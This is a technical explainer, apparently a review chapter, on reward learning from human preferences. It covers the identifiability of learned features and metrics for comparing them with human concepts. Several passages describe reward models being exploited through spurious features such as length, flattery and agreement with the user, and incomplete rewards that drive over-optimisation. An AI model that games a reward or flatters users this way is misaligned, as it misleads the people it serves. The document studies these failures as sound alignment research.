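| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Optimum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement start out low. Later it does harm, though the rewarded total rises throughout. If the process settles at an optimum, every attribute omitted from the reward must be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

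The general model assumes that the person wants more of every attribute, that each uses up some of a shared resource, and that the system keeps going until the rewarded total is as high as it can get. The theorem then says that for any level of utility u, however low, optimisation ends up at or below u if two conditions hold:

1. The set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact for every u. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
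2. The minimum value of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Without the first condition, this guarantee fails for some incomplete rewards. Suppose two attributes share a budget of 10 and the reward counts only the first. If every unit of either attribute adds 1 to utility, utility stays at 10 however many units the system moves from the second to the first. But suppose the first attribute, x, has diminishing returns and is worth ln(1 + x), while each unit of the second below zero still lowers utility by 1. A split of 1,000 and −990 then gives a utility of about 7 − 990 = −983. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, either in a person's utility or in what a resource can produce.

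The theorem's assumption of a shared resource may not hold in practice. If a robot has no feature for laptops, optimisation won't push it to carry the cup close to one unless the detour uses up something, such as time. The theorem also describes the limit of optimisation, and a system that stops early may only improve outcomes, as it does up to the midway point in the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed two remedies. One requires the system to leave all omitted attributes unchanged, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other has the person revise the reward at regular intervals, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the system makes efficient trade-offs and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. But the person has to check the omitted attributes directly, since the rewarded total doesn't reflect them.

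### Merged features

Two features can vary together so closely in the training data that a network needs only one coordinate to represent both. Suppose the robot arm swings wide only when it stays low, so that in every training clip the height equals 6 minus the distance, in tens of centimetres. With the cup's lean fixed, the owner's reward is distance − 0.5 × height, which equals 1.5 × distance − 3 in these clips, so a network that represents only the distance can predict every choice.

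Now an obstacle forces the arm to choose between two new paths. The first passes 40 cm from the laptop at a height of 40 cm, and its true reward is 4 − 2 = 2. The second passes 35 cm away at a height of 25 cm, and its true reward is 3.5 − 1.25 = 2.25. The network predicts rewards of 3 and 2.25, so it picks the first path even though the second is better. Unlike the joint speed in Reacher, the missing feature matters to the owner.

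A linear probe on the training clips wouldn't reveal this, because it could compute the height perfectly from the distance. The test has to use clips in which the two features vary independently.

Something similar may explain why flattery is hard to remove from reward models. Users are often right, so agreeing with them often means being correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a suggestion from the user. The models favored the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time when it was wrong and 60% to almost 100% of the time when it was right. The researchers tried removing a direction for agreement, as they had done for length, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This is consistent with merged features, though a nonlinear method might still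 separate them.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated spurious features, so correcting for one can redirect optimisation towards the others. After a correction for length, optimisation is most likely to shift towards agreement with the user and a confident tone.

It would be natural to respond by giving the network a richer embedding, but some prediction errors have nothing to do with the embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss of a reward model, which is its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of people's pooled choices, into two parts:

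excess loss = average of D(p, q) + average of D(q, r)

Here p is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, q is the average of p over all pairs with the same embedding, and r is the probability the reward model predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. The first part is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The second is the agreement cost, which can stay above zero even with a perfect embedding because people's pooled preferences may not fit any single reward.

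In one example, people compare three responses, A, B and C. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This happens, for instance, if a third of people rank them A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two yes-or-no features describe the responses, with A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1).

An embedding that contains only the first feature can't distinguish A from C, so it gives them the same reward and predicts that half of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. An embedding with both features can distinguish all three, but no set of rewards fits the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. A probability of two thirds requires a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. Those differences add up to 2.08, but the differences around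 a cycle must add up to zero.

In this example, the best reward function for either embedding gives all three responses the same reward. The excess loss is then about 0.057 for each pair of different responses. This is all embedding loss with the first embedding and all agreement cost with the second, richer one.

Dong and colleagues found the same shift in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot replies: as they made the embeddings more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they see as evidence that a richer embedding can hurt. The decomposition doesn't establish this by itself, because a reward model can always ignore the extra detail, so the lowest total it could reach never goes up. Any increase must come from how the researchers fitted the rewards or from limits they placed on them. If people's disagreements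 form a cycle, no new feature of the responses will remove the error, but separate rewards for different people might.

### People with a simplified picture

Even with the right features, a system can misread the preferences of a person who plans with a simplified picture of the situation. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by walking through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

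This differs from the lapses of attention that Merker and colleagues modelled, in which a person knows about a feature but neglects it while demonstrating. Alice pays full attention to what she wants, but she is wrong about what her actions can achieve. Standard methods infer a reward R from a path by assuming that the person planned with the true rules of the environment, T. Rane and colleagues infer R together with the rules that the person had in mind, T′:

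P(R, T′ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T′) · P(R, T′)

They also give an upper bound on how much worse behaviour can get when a system ignores T′. The bound is γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference between T and T′, where γ is the discount factor and Rmax is the largest possible reward, so the potential damage grows quickly as future rewards count for more. The bound is too loose to be informative in a case like Alice's. If she thinks a passage is a wall, the difference is 2, its maximum. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, although no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 in total reward.

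Rane and colleagues built three simulated grid worlds with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that contain passable notches. One simulated person preferred pink but treated the notches as walls, so they could reach pink in only one world and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that they preferred pink, because a preference for pink combined with ignorance of the notches explains all three paths.

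The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred. In this hardest case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but these figures come from only four scenarios. The 70% is better evidence that people take a walker's beliefs into account, since the pink goal was the less visited one.

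To detect this failure, a designer needs scenes where the suspected misunderstanding makes no difference, like the world where the pink goal was reachable without notches. If a person's apparent preference differs between these scenes and others, the cause is more likely to be their beliefs than their values. In the simulation, the researchers knew which misunderstanding to look for and programmed it in as the only alternative to the true rules. They acknowledge that real situations allow far too many possible misunderstandings for this approach.

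## What preference comparisons leave undetermined

A system could avoid every failure in the last section and still learn features that nobody would name. Suppose it has unlimited comparisons from people who understand the scene, no spurious feature correlates with their approval, and its network predicts every choice probability exactly. Many different sets of features would produce the same probabilities. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from specified ambiguities such as order or scale. Comparisons identify differences in reward fairly well, but they can't identify individual features without other kinds of data or further assumptions.

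### Differences in reward

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point. For a chatbot, each prompt has its own unknown zero point, because people compare only replies to the same prompt.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if people's choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, a sufficiently flexible network with enough data recovers the right probability for every pair that the dataset compares. The guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs, though some of them can be worked out by arithmetic. For example, if A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 0.5 higher than C's, then A's is 1.5 higher than C's. But if people compare kitchen clips only with kitchen clips, and office clips only with office clips, the network could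 add any number to all the office rewards without changing any prediction about the data.

If the choices don't fit the model, as with the cyclic preferences in the last section, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. It weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the learned rewards depend partly on which pairs were collected. Pukdee and colleagues also show that when the winning and losing replies come from two independent sources, a reply's reward is the logarithm of how many times likelier the source of winning replies is to produce it than the source of losing ones. For example, if a strong model writes every winner in a synthetic dataset and a weak model writes every loser, and the strong model uses more lists, then lists will raise the reward whether or not people like them.

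In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of all rewards that fit the data the "feasible set." They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. Instead, they propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the set. The size of that error shows how uninformative the data are for a given purpose.

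In the kitchen and office case, suppose every clip's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each room has two clips whose rewards differ by 0.2. The data determine the difference between the two kitchen clips exactly, so the worst-case error in estimating it is 0. The difference between the better kitchen clip and the better office clip could be anything from −0.8 to 0.8. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which could be wrong by as much as 0.8.

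### The change of basis

Even when we know every difference in reward exactly, we don't know the features behind it. Write user i's reward for a trajectory τ as a weighted sum, wᵢᵀφ(τ), where φ(τ) is the list of feature values and wᵢ is the list of user weights. (The raised T only means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Now take any invertible matrix M, which is a recipe for mixing features that we can undo. Use it to define new features and new weights:

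φ′(τ) = Mφ(τ)  and  wᵢ′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀwᵢ

The new reward is

wᵢ′ᵀφ′(τ) = wᵢᵀM⁻¹Mφ(τ) = wᵢᵀφ(τ)

The mixing and its inverse cancel, so every user's reward for every trajectory stays the same, and so does every choice probability.

For example, suppose the features are a robot's speed s and its clearance c from the nearest object. User A cares only about speed, with weights (2, 0), and user B cares only about clearance, with weights (0, 2). Replace the features with their sum, s + c, and their difference, s − c. User A's reward of 2s equals (s + c) + (s − c), so A's weights become (1, 1). User B's reward of 2c equals (s + c) − (s − c), so B's weights become (1, −1). The table compares the two feature sets on a pair of trajectories, the first with 1 unit more speed and 0.5 units less clearance than the second.

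| | Features s and c | Features s + c and s − c |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in features | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| A's weights | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A's difference in reward | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |
| Probability that A picks the first | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B's weights | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| B's difference in reward | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |
| Probability that B picks the first | 0.27 | 0.27 |

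More comparisons won't distinguish the two versions. More users won't either, because the same matrix works for everyone. A third user with weights (a, b) in one version has weights ((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2) in the other. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove this for any model that fits labels using a weighted sum of features. The best fit makes the same predictions for every invertible mixture of the features. The researchers note that a designer therefore can't use a model's fit on held-out data to find better-separated features.

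A matrix that mixes 64 features has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of entries gives an invertible matrix, so many different sets of features fit the same comparisons. Which set an analyst uses also affects conclusions about people. In the basis of s + 3c and c, A's weights are (2, −6) and B's are (0, 2). Analysts often measure the similarity of two lists of weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. For A and B, it is 0 in the original basis and −0.95 in this one. An analyst who groups users by their weights could therefore conclude from the same choices either that A and B have unrelated preferences or that they want nearly opposite things.

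Comparisons do determine the span of the features, the set of all rewards we can build by reweighting them, as long as users vary enough. For m features, Lachapelle and colleagues require m inputs with linearly independent feature vectors and m tasks with linearly independent weight vectors. A network with m coordinates that fits perfectly must then have learned the true features up to an invertible matrix. They prove this for direct labels. With comparisons, the same argument applies to differences in features, so an unknown constant may also be added to each feature.

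This matches the earlier simulation with 25 tasks, in which the network found the right plane but no particular axes in it. Reward Basis Decomposition, which fits one feature basis to many users of a language model, starts with the same ambiguity about the axes. Even with judgements about which behaviours are alike, the features can still be rotated.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Collecting richer answers can reduce the freedom. A person may feel unable to choose between a slower path and a faster one that passes closer to the laptop. Researchers commonly discard such pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats them as evidence that the person has conflicting objectives. Its setting allows four answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or the two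 are incomparable.

Let δ be the list of differences between the two trajectories on each of d objectives. The model gives each answer a score:

- first better: half the sum of δ
- second better: minus half the sum of δ
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ√d · std(δ) + β

Here std is the standard deviation, which is large when the objectives disagree, and α, β and γ describe how readily this person gives the last two answers. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

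Suppose the objectives are speed and clearance, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. One path is better by 2 on speed and worse by 2 on clearance. The differences sum to zero, so in an ordinary comparison a person would be equally likely to choose either path, as if the two were identical. But the probability of answering "incomparable" is 0.82 for this pair and 0.22 for two identical paths. The "incomparable" answer therefore provides information about the separate objectives that ordinary comparisons lack.

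Drago and colleagues prove that the sum of the objectives is identifiable from that information. They also prove that two objectives are identifiable up to swapping their labels and an unknown scale of conflict, and that three or more are identifiable only up to a continuous family of rotations and reflections.

This is because the probabilities depend on δ only through its sum and its standard deviation. With two objectives, each difference is the average plus or minus the same number, so only swapping the two differences preserves both. With three objectives, other changes can preserve them too. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same standard deviation, so a path that wins by 3 on one objective and ties on the others has the same answer probabilities as a path that loses by 1 on one objective and wins by 2 on each of the other two.

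The unknown scale matters even for two objectives. If we halve the disagreement between them and double γ, every probability stays the same. So if the true objectives are s and c, the method could instead learn 0.75s + 0.25c and 0.25s + 0.75c. A learned feature is pinned if the data or assumptions force it to match one human-defined feature, apart from order and scale, so this method pins two objectives only if we already know γ.

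The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the number of objectives and has a list of features from which to build them. For k features, people must compare at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences, or 2,080 for 64 features. The theorem further assumes that people answer "incomparable" only when objectives conflict, but real people may also say it because they are confused or lack information. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four kinds of answer can't satisfactorily identify an arbitrary number of objectives. For some purposes this does no harm, because the best behaviour for the sum of the objectives is the same in every version.

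### Assuming that users care about few features

Designers can also keep the same questions and assume something about the users. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that weights are sparse, meaning that each task (here, each user) depends on only a few of the features. Users A and B have two nonzero weights between them in the basis of s and c, and four in the basis of s + c and s − c. Choosing the basis with the fewest nonzero weights recovers speed and clearance.

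Finding the basis with the fewest nonzero weights is computationally intractable, so researchers instead penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example, this sum is 4 in both bases, but doubling every feature and halving every weight would reduce it to 2 without changing any prediction. The features therefore need a fixed scale, and Lachapelle and colleagues suggest using standard normalisation layers to set it.

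Suppose s and c are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Their sum and difference each have a variance of 2, so we divide both by √2 to make their variance 1, and all four weights grow from 1 to √2 in size. The total is 5.66 for the mixtures and 4 for the original features, so the penalty selects the originals. If s and c have a correlation of 0.8, the mixtures' total is 5.06, so the penalty still selects the originals, but by a smaller margin.

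The theorem itself uses the count of nonzero weights and assumes infinitely many tasks. Under its assumptions, the learned features equal the true ones, apart from order and scale, if the learned weights fit perfectly and no task uses more features than it needs. These assumptions include two conditions on the users, besides the variation needed to determine the span.

1. Users who care about the same features must weight them in many different proportions. Suppose everyone had weights of (1, 1) or (1, −1) on speed and clearance. Then s + c and s − c would be the sparser basis, and the method would choose the mixtures.
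2. For every feature, the users who ignore it must between them care about all the others. In the cup example, this holds if some people care about distance and height, some about height and lean, and some about distance and lean. It fails if everyone who cares about height also cares about lean and vice versa, which is plausible because both affect spills. Height and lean could then stay mixed.

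Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on images of simple 3D scenes, with numerical labels computed from known factors using random sparse weights. They scored each method by the correlation between the learned and true factors. With a suitable penalty, the sparse method scored high even when the true factors were strongly correlated with each other. Fitting the features without sparsity and then applying independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent mixtures, did much worse on correlated factors. Except when the penalty was very strong, all the methods found the right span, so the gap in scores came from the choice of basis.

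Whether people's weights are sparse has to be tested with people, and this experiment collected no preferences from them. The owner of a waterproof laptop might care slightly about the distance instead of ignoring it. A small weight counts the same as a large one in the theorem, so many such users could break the second requirement.

### Assuming that weights are never negative

Everyone prefers the same direction on some features. Nobody wants more spilled coffee, for instance, so a designer might require every user weight to be zero or more. This rules out the basis of s + c and s − c, in which B has a weight of −1.

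But requiring non-negative weights doesn't rule out every mixture. Take the features s − 0.5c and c, the first of which combines speed with closeness to objects. User A's reward of 2s equals 2(s − 0.5c) + c, so A's weights are (2, 1), and B's are (0, 2). No weight is negative, and the choice probabilities for the pair in the table are still 0.88 and 0.27. No other users would rule out more mixtures, since A and B each care about only one of s and c. If the users' weights on s and c were less extreme, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), even more mixtures would fit, including one whose two features are the users' complete rewards.

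Ruling out s − 0.5c requires a further condition on the features, such as that they can't be negative either. If the data include a trajectory with some clearance and no speed, s − 0.5c would be negative there, so it is no longer allowed. In general, requiring non-negative weights and features determines two features, up to order and scale, if for each feature there is a user who cares only about it and a trajectory that shows only it. Neither the matrix M nor its inverse can then have negative entries, so M can only reorder and rescale the features. Since comparisons don't determine where each feature's zero is, the designer would also have to supply a reference trajectory on which both features are zero.

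### Separating spurious features from the rest

A designer may not need to identify every feature. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) aim only to separate the spurious features from the others. The features they keep may be mixed with one another in any invertible way, but must contain nothing from the spurious ones.

Their first theorem covers the case in which the designer has a surrogate, an observed marker of the spurious feature, such as whether a chatbot's reply is short or long. It assumes that an invertible process turns hidden variables into text, and that some of these variables are independent of the marker while the others depend on it. It also assumes sufficient variability, meaning that any event involving the spurious variables has a different probability for at least two values of the marker. A model that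 reproduces the data under these assumptions recovers the independent variables up to an invertible transformation.

The proof is by contradiction. The learned features must have the same distribution among short replies as among long ones. If they depended on a spurious variable, some range of their values would be more common in one group than in the other. Two values of the marker are enough, whereas an earlier result needed at least 2n + 1 values for n spurious variables.

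The method's definition of "spurious" is broad because it keeps only features that are independent of the marker. For example, if the marker is length and longer replies really are more complete, then completeness depends on length and, under the theorem, counts as spurious.

The second theorem requires several people to label the data, but no marker. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of some subset of the hidden variables, plus noise. The theorem uses the assumptions of Lachapelle and colleagues, except for the requirement about users who ignore a feature. Under these assumptions, the variables that everyone uses are identifiable as a group. For example, if one person's reward depends on variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5, then variables 3 and 4 can be recovered, possibly mixed with each other.

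The shared group contains exactly the legitimate features if every labeller uses all of them and no spurious feature influences every labeller. If everyone values correctness and clarity, while one person is also swayed by lists and another by flattery, the group contains only correctness and clarity. But if everyone is swayed by length, nothing in the data distinguishes length from a real reason for approval, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. A legitimate feature can just as easily be left out. If a housemate with a waterproof keyboard ignores the distance to the laptop, distance drops out of the shared group, although the laptop's owner has a good reason to care about it.

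Ng and colleagues based a method called CARD on the first theorem. An autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them, splits the numbers into a spurious part and a part to keep. A penalty discourages dependence between the marker and the part to keep. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model then learns from that part alone. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the researchers used nonlinear regression to predict the true variables from the learned ones and vice versa. The average R² was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

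They then tested two biases in text. For sycophancy, they used questions in which the user suggests an answer, and added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some replies. In training, the phrase went with correct replies 80% of the time, and the test sets varied this from 10% to 80%. For concept bias, they trained on shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test sets changed this pattern to varying degrees. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy on any test set. CRM, an earlier method, adds a penalty to make rewards insensitive to the spurious feature.

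| Method | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Standard reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random rewards | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD did best on both, though 0.60 is not far above chance. The separation seems to explain only part of the gain. In another test, a reward model trained on all of the autoencoder's numbers, including the spurious part, reached 0.55 on the shoe reviews, so discarding that part added only 0.05. Discarding it had a clearer effect on a direct measure of concept bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

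The sycophancy test also fits the theorem poorly. Correct replies contained the phrase more often than wrong ones, so if the marker records the phrase, the two aren't independent and the theorem doesn't protect correctness. A fixed phrase is also much easier to remove than the general tendency to agree, which Fein and colleagues couldn't separate from correctness. None of the experiments tested the second theorem, which models noisy reward scores rather than comparisons.

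### Nonlinear features

The change of basis uses a matrix because rewards are weighted sums of features. If rewards can depend on features in any way, we can replace the features φ with h(φ) for any invertible function h, linear or not, and leave every reward unchanged by having each reward function undo h first. For example, one network might represent clearance in centimetres and another might represent its logarithm. That difference would be easy to spot, but h can also mix features.

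If speed and clearance vary independently across the recordings, a designer could look for coordinates that do the same. This approach, the basis of independent component analysis, works for linear mixtures if the features don't follow a normal distribution, but it fails for nonlinear mixtures. Ng and colleagues, citing results from 1999 and 2019, explain that in the nonlinear case there are infinitely many ways to reproduce the data with independent variables that still mix the true ones.

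One way to construct such variables is to convert speed and clearance to percentiles, convert the percentiles to scores on a standard normal distribution, rotate the scores by 45 degrees, and convert them back to percentiles. Two independent standard normal variables stay independent and normal when rotated, so the new coordinates are as independent as speed and clearance, but each one mixes the two. For example, a path at the 84th percentile for speed and the 50th for clearance has scores of about 1 and 0. After the rotation, both scores are about 0.71, which puts the path at the 76th percentile on both new coordinates.

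Researchers have restored identifiability by adding assumptions. Some use data from several sources or periods in which the hidden variables have different distributions. Others restrict how the hidden variables can combine to produce the observations, for example by requiring each observation to depend on only a few variables. Recordings from kitchens with different layouts might work for the robot, but only if the layouts change the features' distributions in enough different ways.

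### When two learners' variables must correspond

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider a person and a robot that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. The paper gives conditions under which the person's latent must be a function of the robot's, whatever latent the robot has learned. These conditions concern the structure of the world, not the weights that people place on features.

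The answer involves two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are two distant portions of the gas. We can determine the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, the details of one portion don't help us predict the details of the other.

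If the person's latent is natural and the robot's satisfies mediation, then the person's latent is a function of the robot's. The robot's latent must contain all the information that the two observations share, and the person's latent is part of that information because it can be determined from either observation. The conditions are also necessary. The robot could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. It could equally use X₂. The person's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of the robot's only if it is a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

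If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both batches. The bias therefore nearly determines the majority result.

Suppose the observations are two recordings of the kitchen from different days. If the laptop never moves and both recordings show it, its position is redundant, meaning that either recording reveals it. If the recordings have nothing else in common, its position also satisfies mediation, so it is a natural latent. A robot whose latent accounts for whatever the recordings share must then represent the laptop's position in some form. The arm's speed on one day is not a natural latent, because the other day's recording doesn't reveal it.

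Natural latents don't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if we can compute some quantity from either observation and the observations are independent once we know it. Two learners who both have natural latents can still encode them differently, because the theorem guarantees only that each can compute the other's. If the two recordings share the same lighting as well as the laptop's position, the natural latent is the combination of both, and the robot's encoding can mix them. The laptop's position could then be a nonlinear function of many coordinates, which a linear probe might fail to find.

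## How a match is tested

Researchers compare learned features with human ones in several ways, and the scores are easy to misread because they measure different things. Some tests check only the reward, some check whether the embedding contains the human features, and some check single coordinates. Most do not show whether a match holds in new situations unless they include such situations.

### Predicting choices

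The most common test is held-out preference accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the learned reward favours the option the person chose. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues measured it for 20 simulated people. For each person, they used 80% of the comparisons to train a small reward network on top of the embedding and the remaining 20% to test it.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses a similar test to argue that a robot's features are simple and few. It fits a linear reward to embeddings of 8 to 128 coordinates and tracks how closely the reward matches the user's preferences over 100 comparisons. If a linear reward on eight coordinates matches them closely, the embedding represents what the user cares about compactly.

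A change of basis doesn't affect accuracy, so speed s and clearance c predict choices exactly as well as s + c and s − c. High accuracy shows that the features are good enough to predict this kind of choice, but not which features they are.

### Linear probes

A linear probe directly tests whether the features people name can be predicted from the learned embedding. The researcher collects trajectories with known values of those features, freezes the embedding, and fits a linear regression from it to the feature values on 80% of the trajectories. The mean squared error on the other 20% is called the feature prediction error, and it is the usual score in work on robot rewards. Many papers instead report R², the share of a feature's variance that the regression explains. For features scaled to a variance of 1, R² is 1 minus the error.

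A low error means the embedding contains the human features in a form that is easy to read out. Whether an error counts as low depends on a baseline. Bobu and colleagues used the embedding of an untrained network as theirs, because even random combinations of the inputs carry some information about the features.

The result also depends on how flexible the probe is. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, point out that a linear probe does poorly on raw images, while a flexible enough one can recover everything in them. They therefore plot the probe's error against its capacity and score an embedding's ease of use by how early the error falls. On images with seven known factors, embeddings of 10 and 500 coordinates contained almost the same information (0.99 and 1.0 on a scale up to 1), but the smaller one scored 0.72 for ease of use and the larger one 0.93. So a linear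 probe can do better on an embedding just because it is larger.

The more serious problem is that a probe can't detect mixing. As with the earlier mixtures of distance and height, the probe recovers s and c exactly from s + c and s − c, even though neither coordinate tracks either feature closely. Suppose s and c are independent and each has a variance of 1. The covariance of s with s + c is then 1, and the standard deviation of s + c is √2, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairings have the same correlation in absolute value.

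### Matching coordinates one to one

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, tests single coordinates. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes the procedure: compute the correlation between every learned coordinate and every true feature, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and average over the pairs. With d features and d coordinates, *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes it as

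MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |Cⱼ,π(j)|

where C is the table of correlations and π is a pairing. Absolute values are used because a coordinate that measures minus the speed is as good as one that measures speed. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found 62 recent papers on recovering hidden variables, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on the disentanglement scores described below.

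The pair s + c and s − c has an MCC of 0.71, which looks respectable for coordinates that are as mixed as they could be. The pair 2s + c and s + 2c reaches 0.89, though a third of each coordinate's weight is on the wrong feature. If s and c have a correlation of 0.8, that pair reaches 0.98. Joshi and colleagues prove that correlated features push MCC towards 1 for typical linear mixtures. (The pair s + c and s − c is an exception. Its score falls to 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8, because s − c then has little in common with either feature.)

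One remedy is to score the embedding on data without the correlation. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) trains its models on correlated features but scores them on samples where the features vary independently. This is easy in a simulator, where the researcher can set the height of a robot's hand separately from its distance to a laptop, but much harder with recordings of people.

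Small samples also inflate MCC, because with enough coordinates to choose from, some will correlate with a feature by chance. Joshi and colleagues show that the score of a random embedding grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n labelled samples. For 64 coordinates and 100 labelled trajectories, that is about 0.29. They consider MCC unreliable when there are fewer than ten samples per coordinate, and advise reporting the score of a random embedding of the same size.

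MCC can also fail to detect an omitted feature. It is usually averaged over matched pairs only, so an embedding that perfectly retains only one of ten features still scores 1. R² averaged over all ten would be about 0.1 if the features are independent.

MCC can also penalise an embedding that keeps the features separate. If a network stores a robot's heading as a sine and a cosine, neither number alone correlates perfectly with the angle, though together they determine it. A logarithm of the clearance also scores below 1, but using rank correlations instead of ordinary ones fixes that case.

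Readers also have to check which version of MCC a paper reports. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) distinguishes strong MCC, which compares the coordinates as they are, from weak MCC, which first applies the best linear map. Weak MCC would give s + c and s − c a perfect score, so, like a probe, it doesn't detect that these features mix s and c.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

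A mixed coordinate and a feature spread over several coordinates are different faults, and a single correlation score merges them. The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, separate them. A probe first predicts each human feature from the learned coordinates. For each feature, the researcher takes the sizes of the probe's weights and scales them to add up to 1, which gives each coordinate's share in predicting that feature. Eastwood and colleagues define the three scores as follows:

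- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one feature. A coordinate's score is 1 minus the entropy of its shares across features, after rescaling them to add up to 1. The average counts coordinates in proportion to how much the probe uses them.
- Completeness is high if each feature needs only one coordinate. A feature's score is 1 minus the entropy of its shares across coordinates.
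- Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's error.

The logarithms in the entropies use the number of features or coordinates as their base, so each entropy runs from 0 to 1. The table applies the scores to four made-up embeddings, again with s and c independent and of variance 1. In the third embedding, the network records the robot's speed separately for each half of the path, and we assume the speeds in the two halves vary independently and by the same amount.

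| Learned coordinates | Informativeness | Disentanglement | Completeness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s and −c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s + c and s − c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| First-half speed, second-half speed, c | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| s + c and an unrelated number | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

The third embedding is quite readable, since each coordinate relates to only one feature. The fourth merges the two features, and its completeness is perfect only because the probe uses the same coordinate for both.

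Eastwood and colleagues prove that each standardised coordinate equals one human feature, apart from order and sign, if all three scores are 1, the probe is linear, and there are as many coordinates as features. Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. A coordinate with 90% of its importance on one feature and 10% on another has a disentanglement score of only 0.53. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the use of entropy for a similar reason, and describes a case in which a good representation scores just 0.6.

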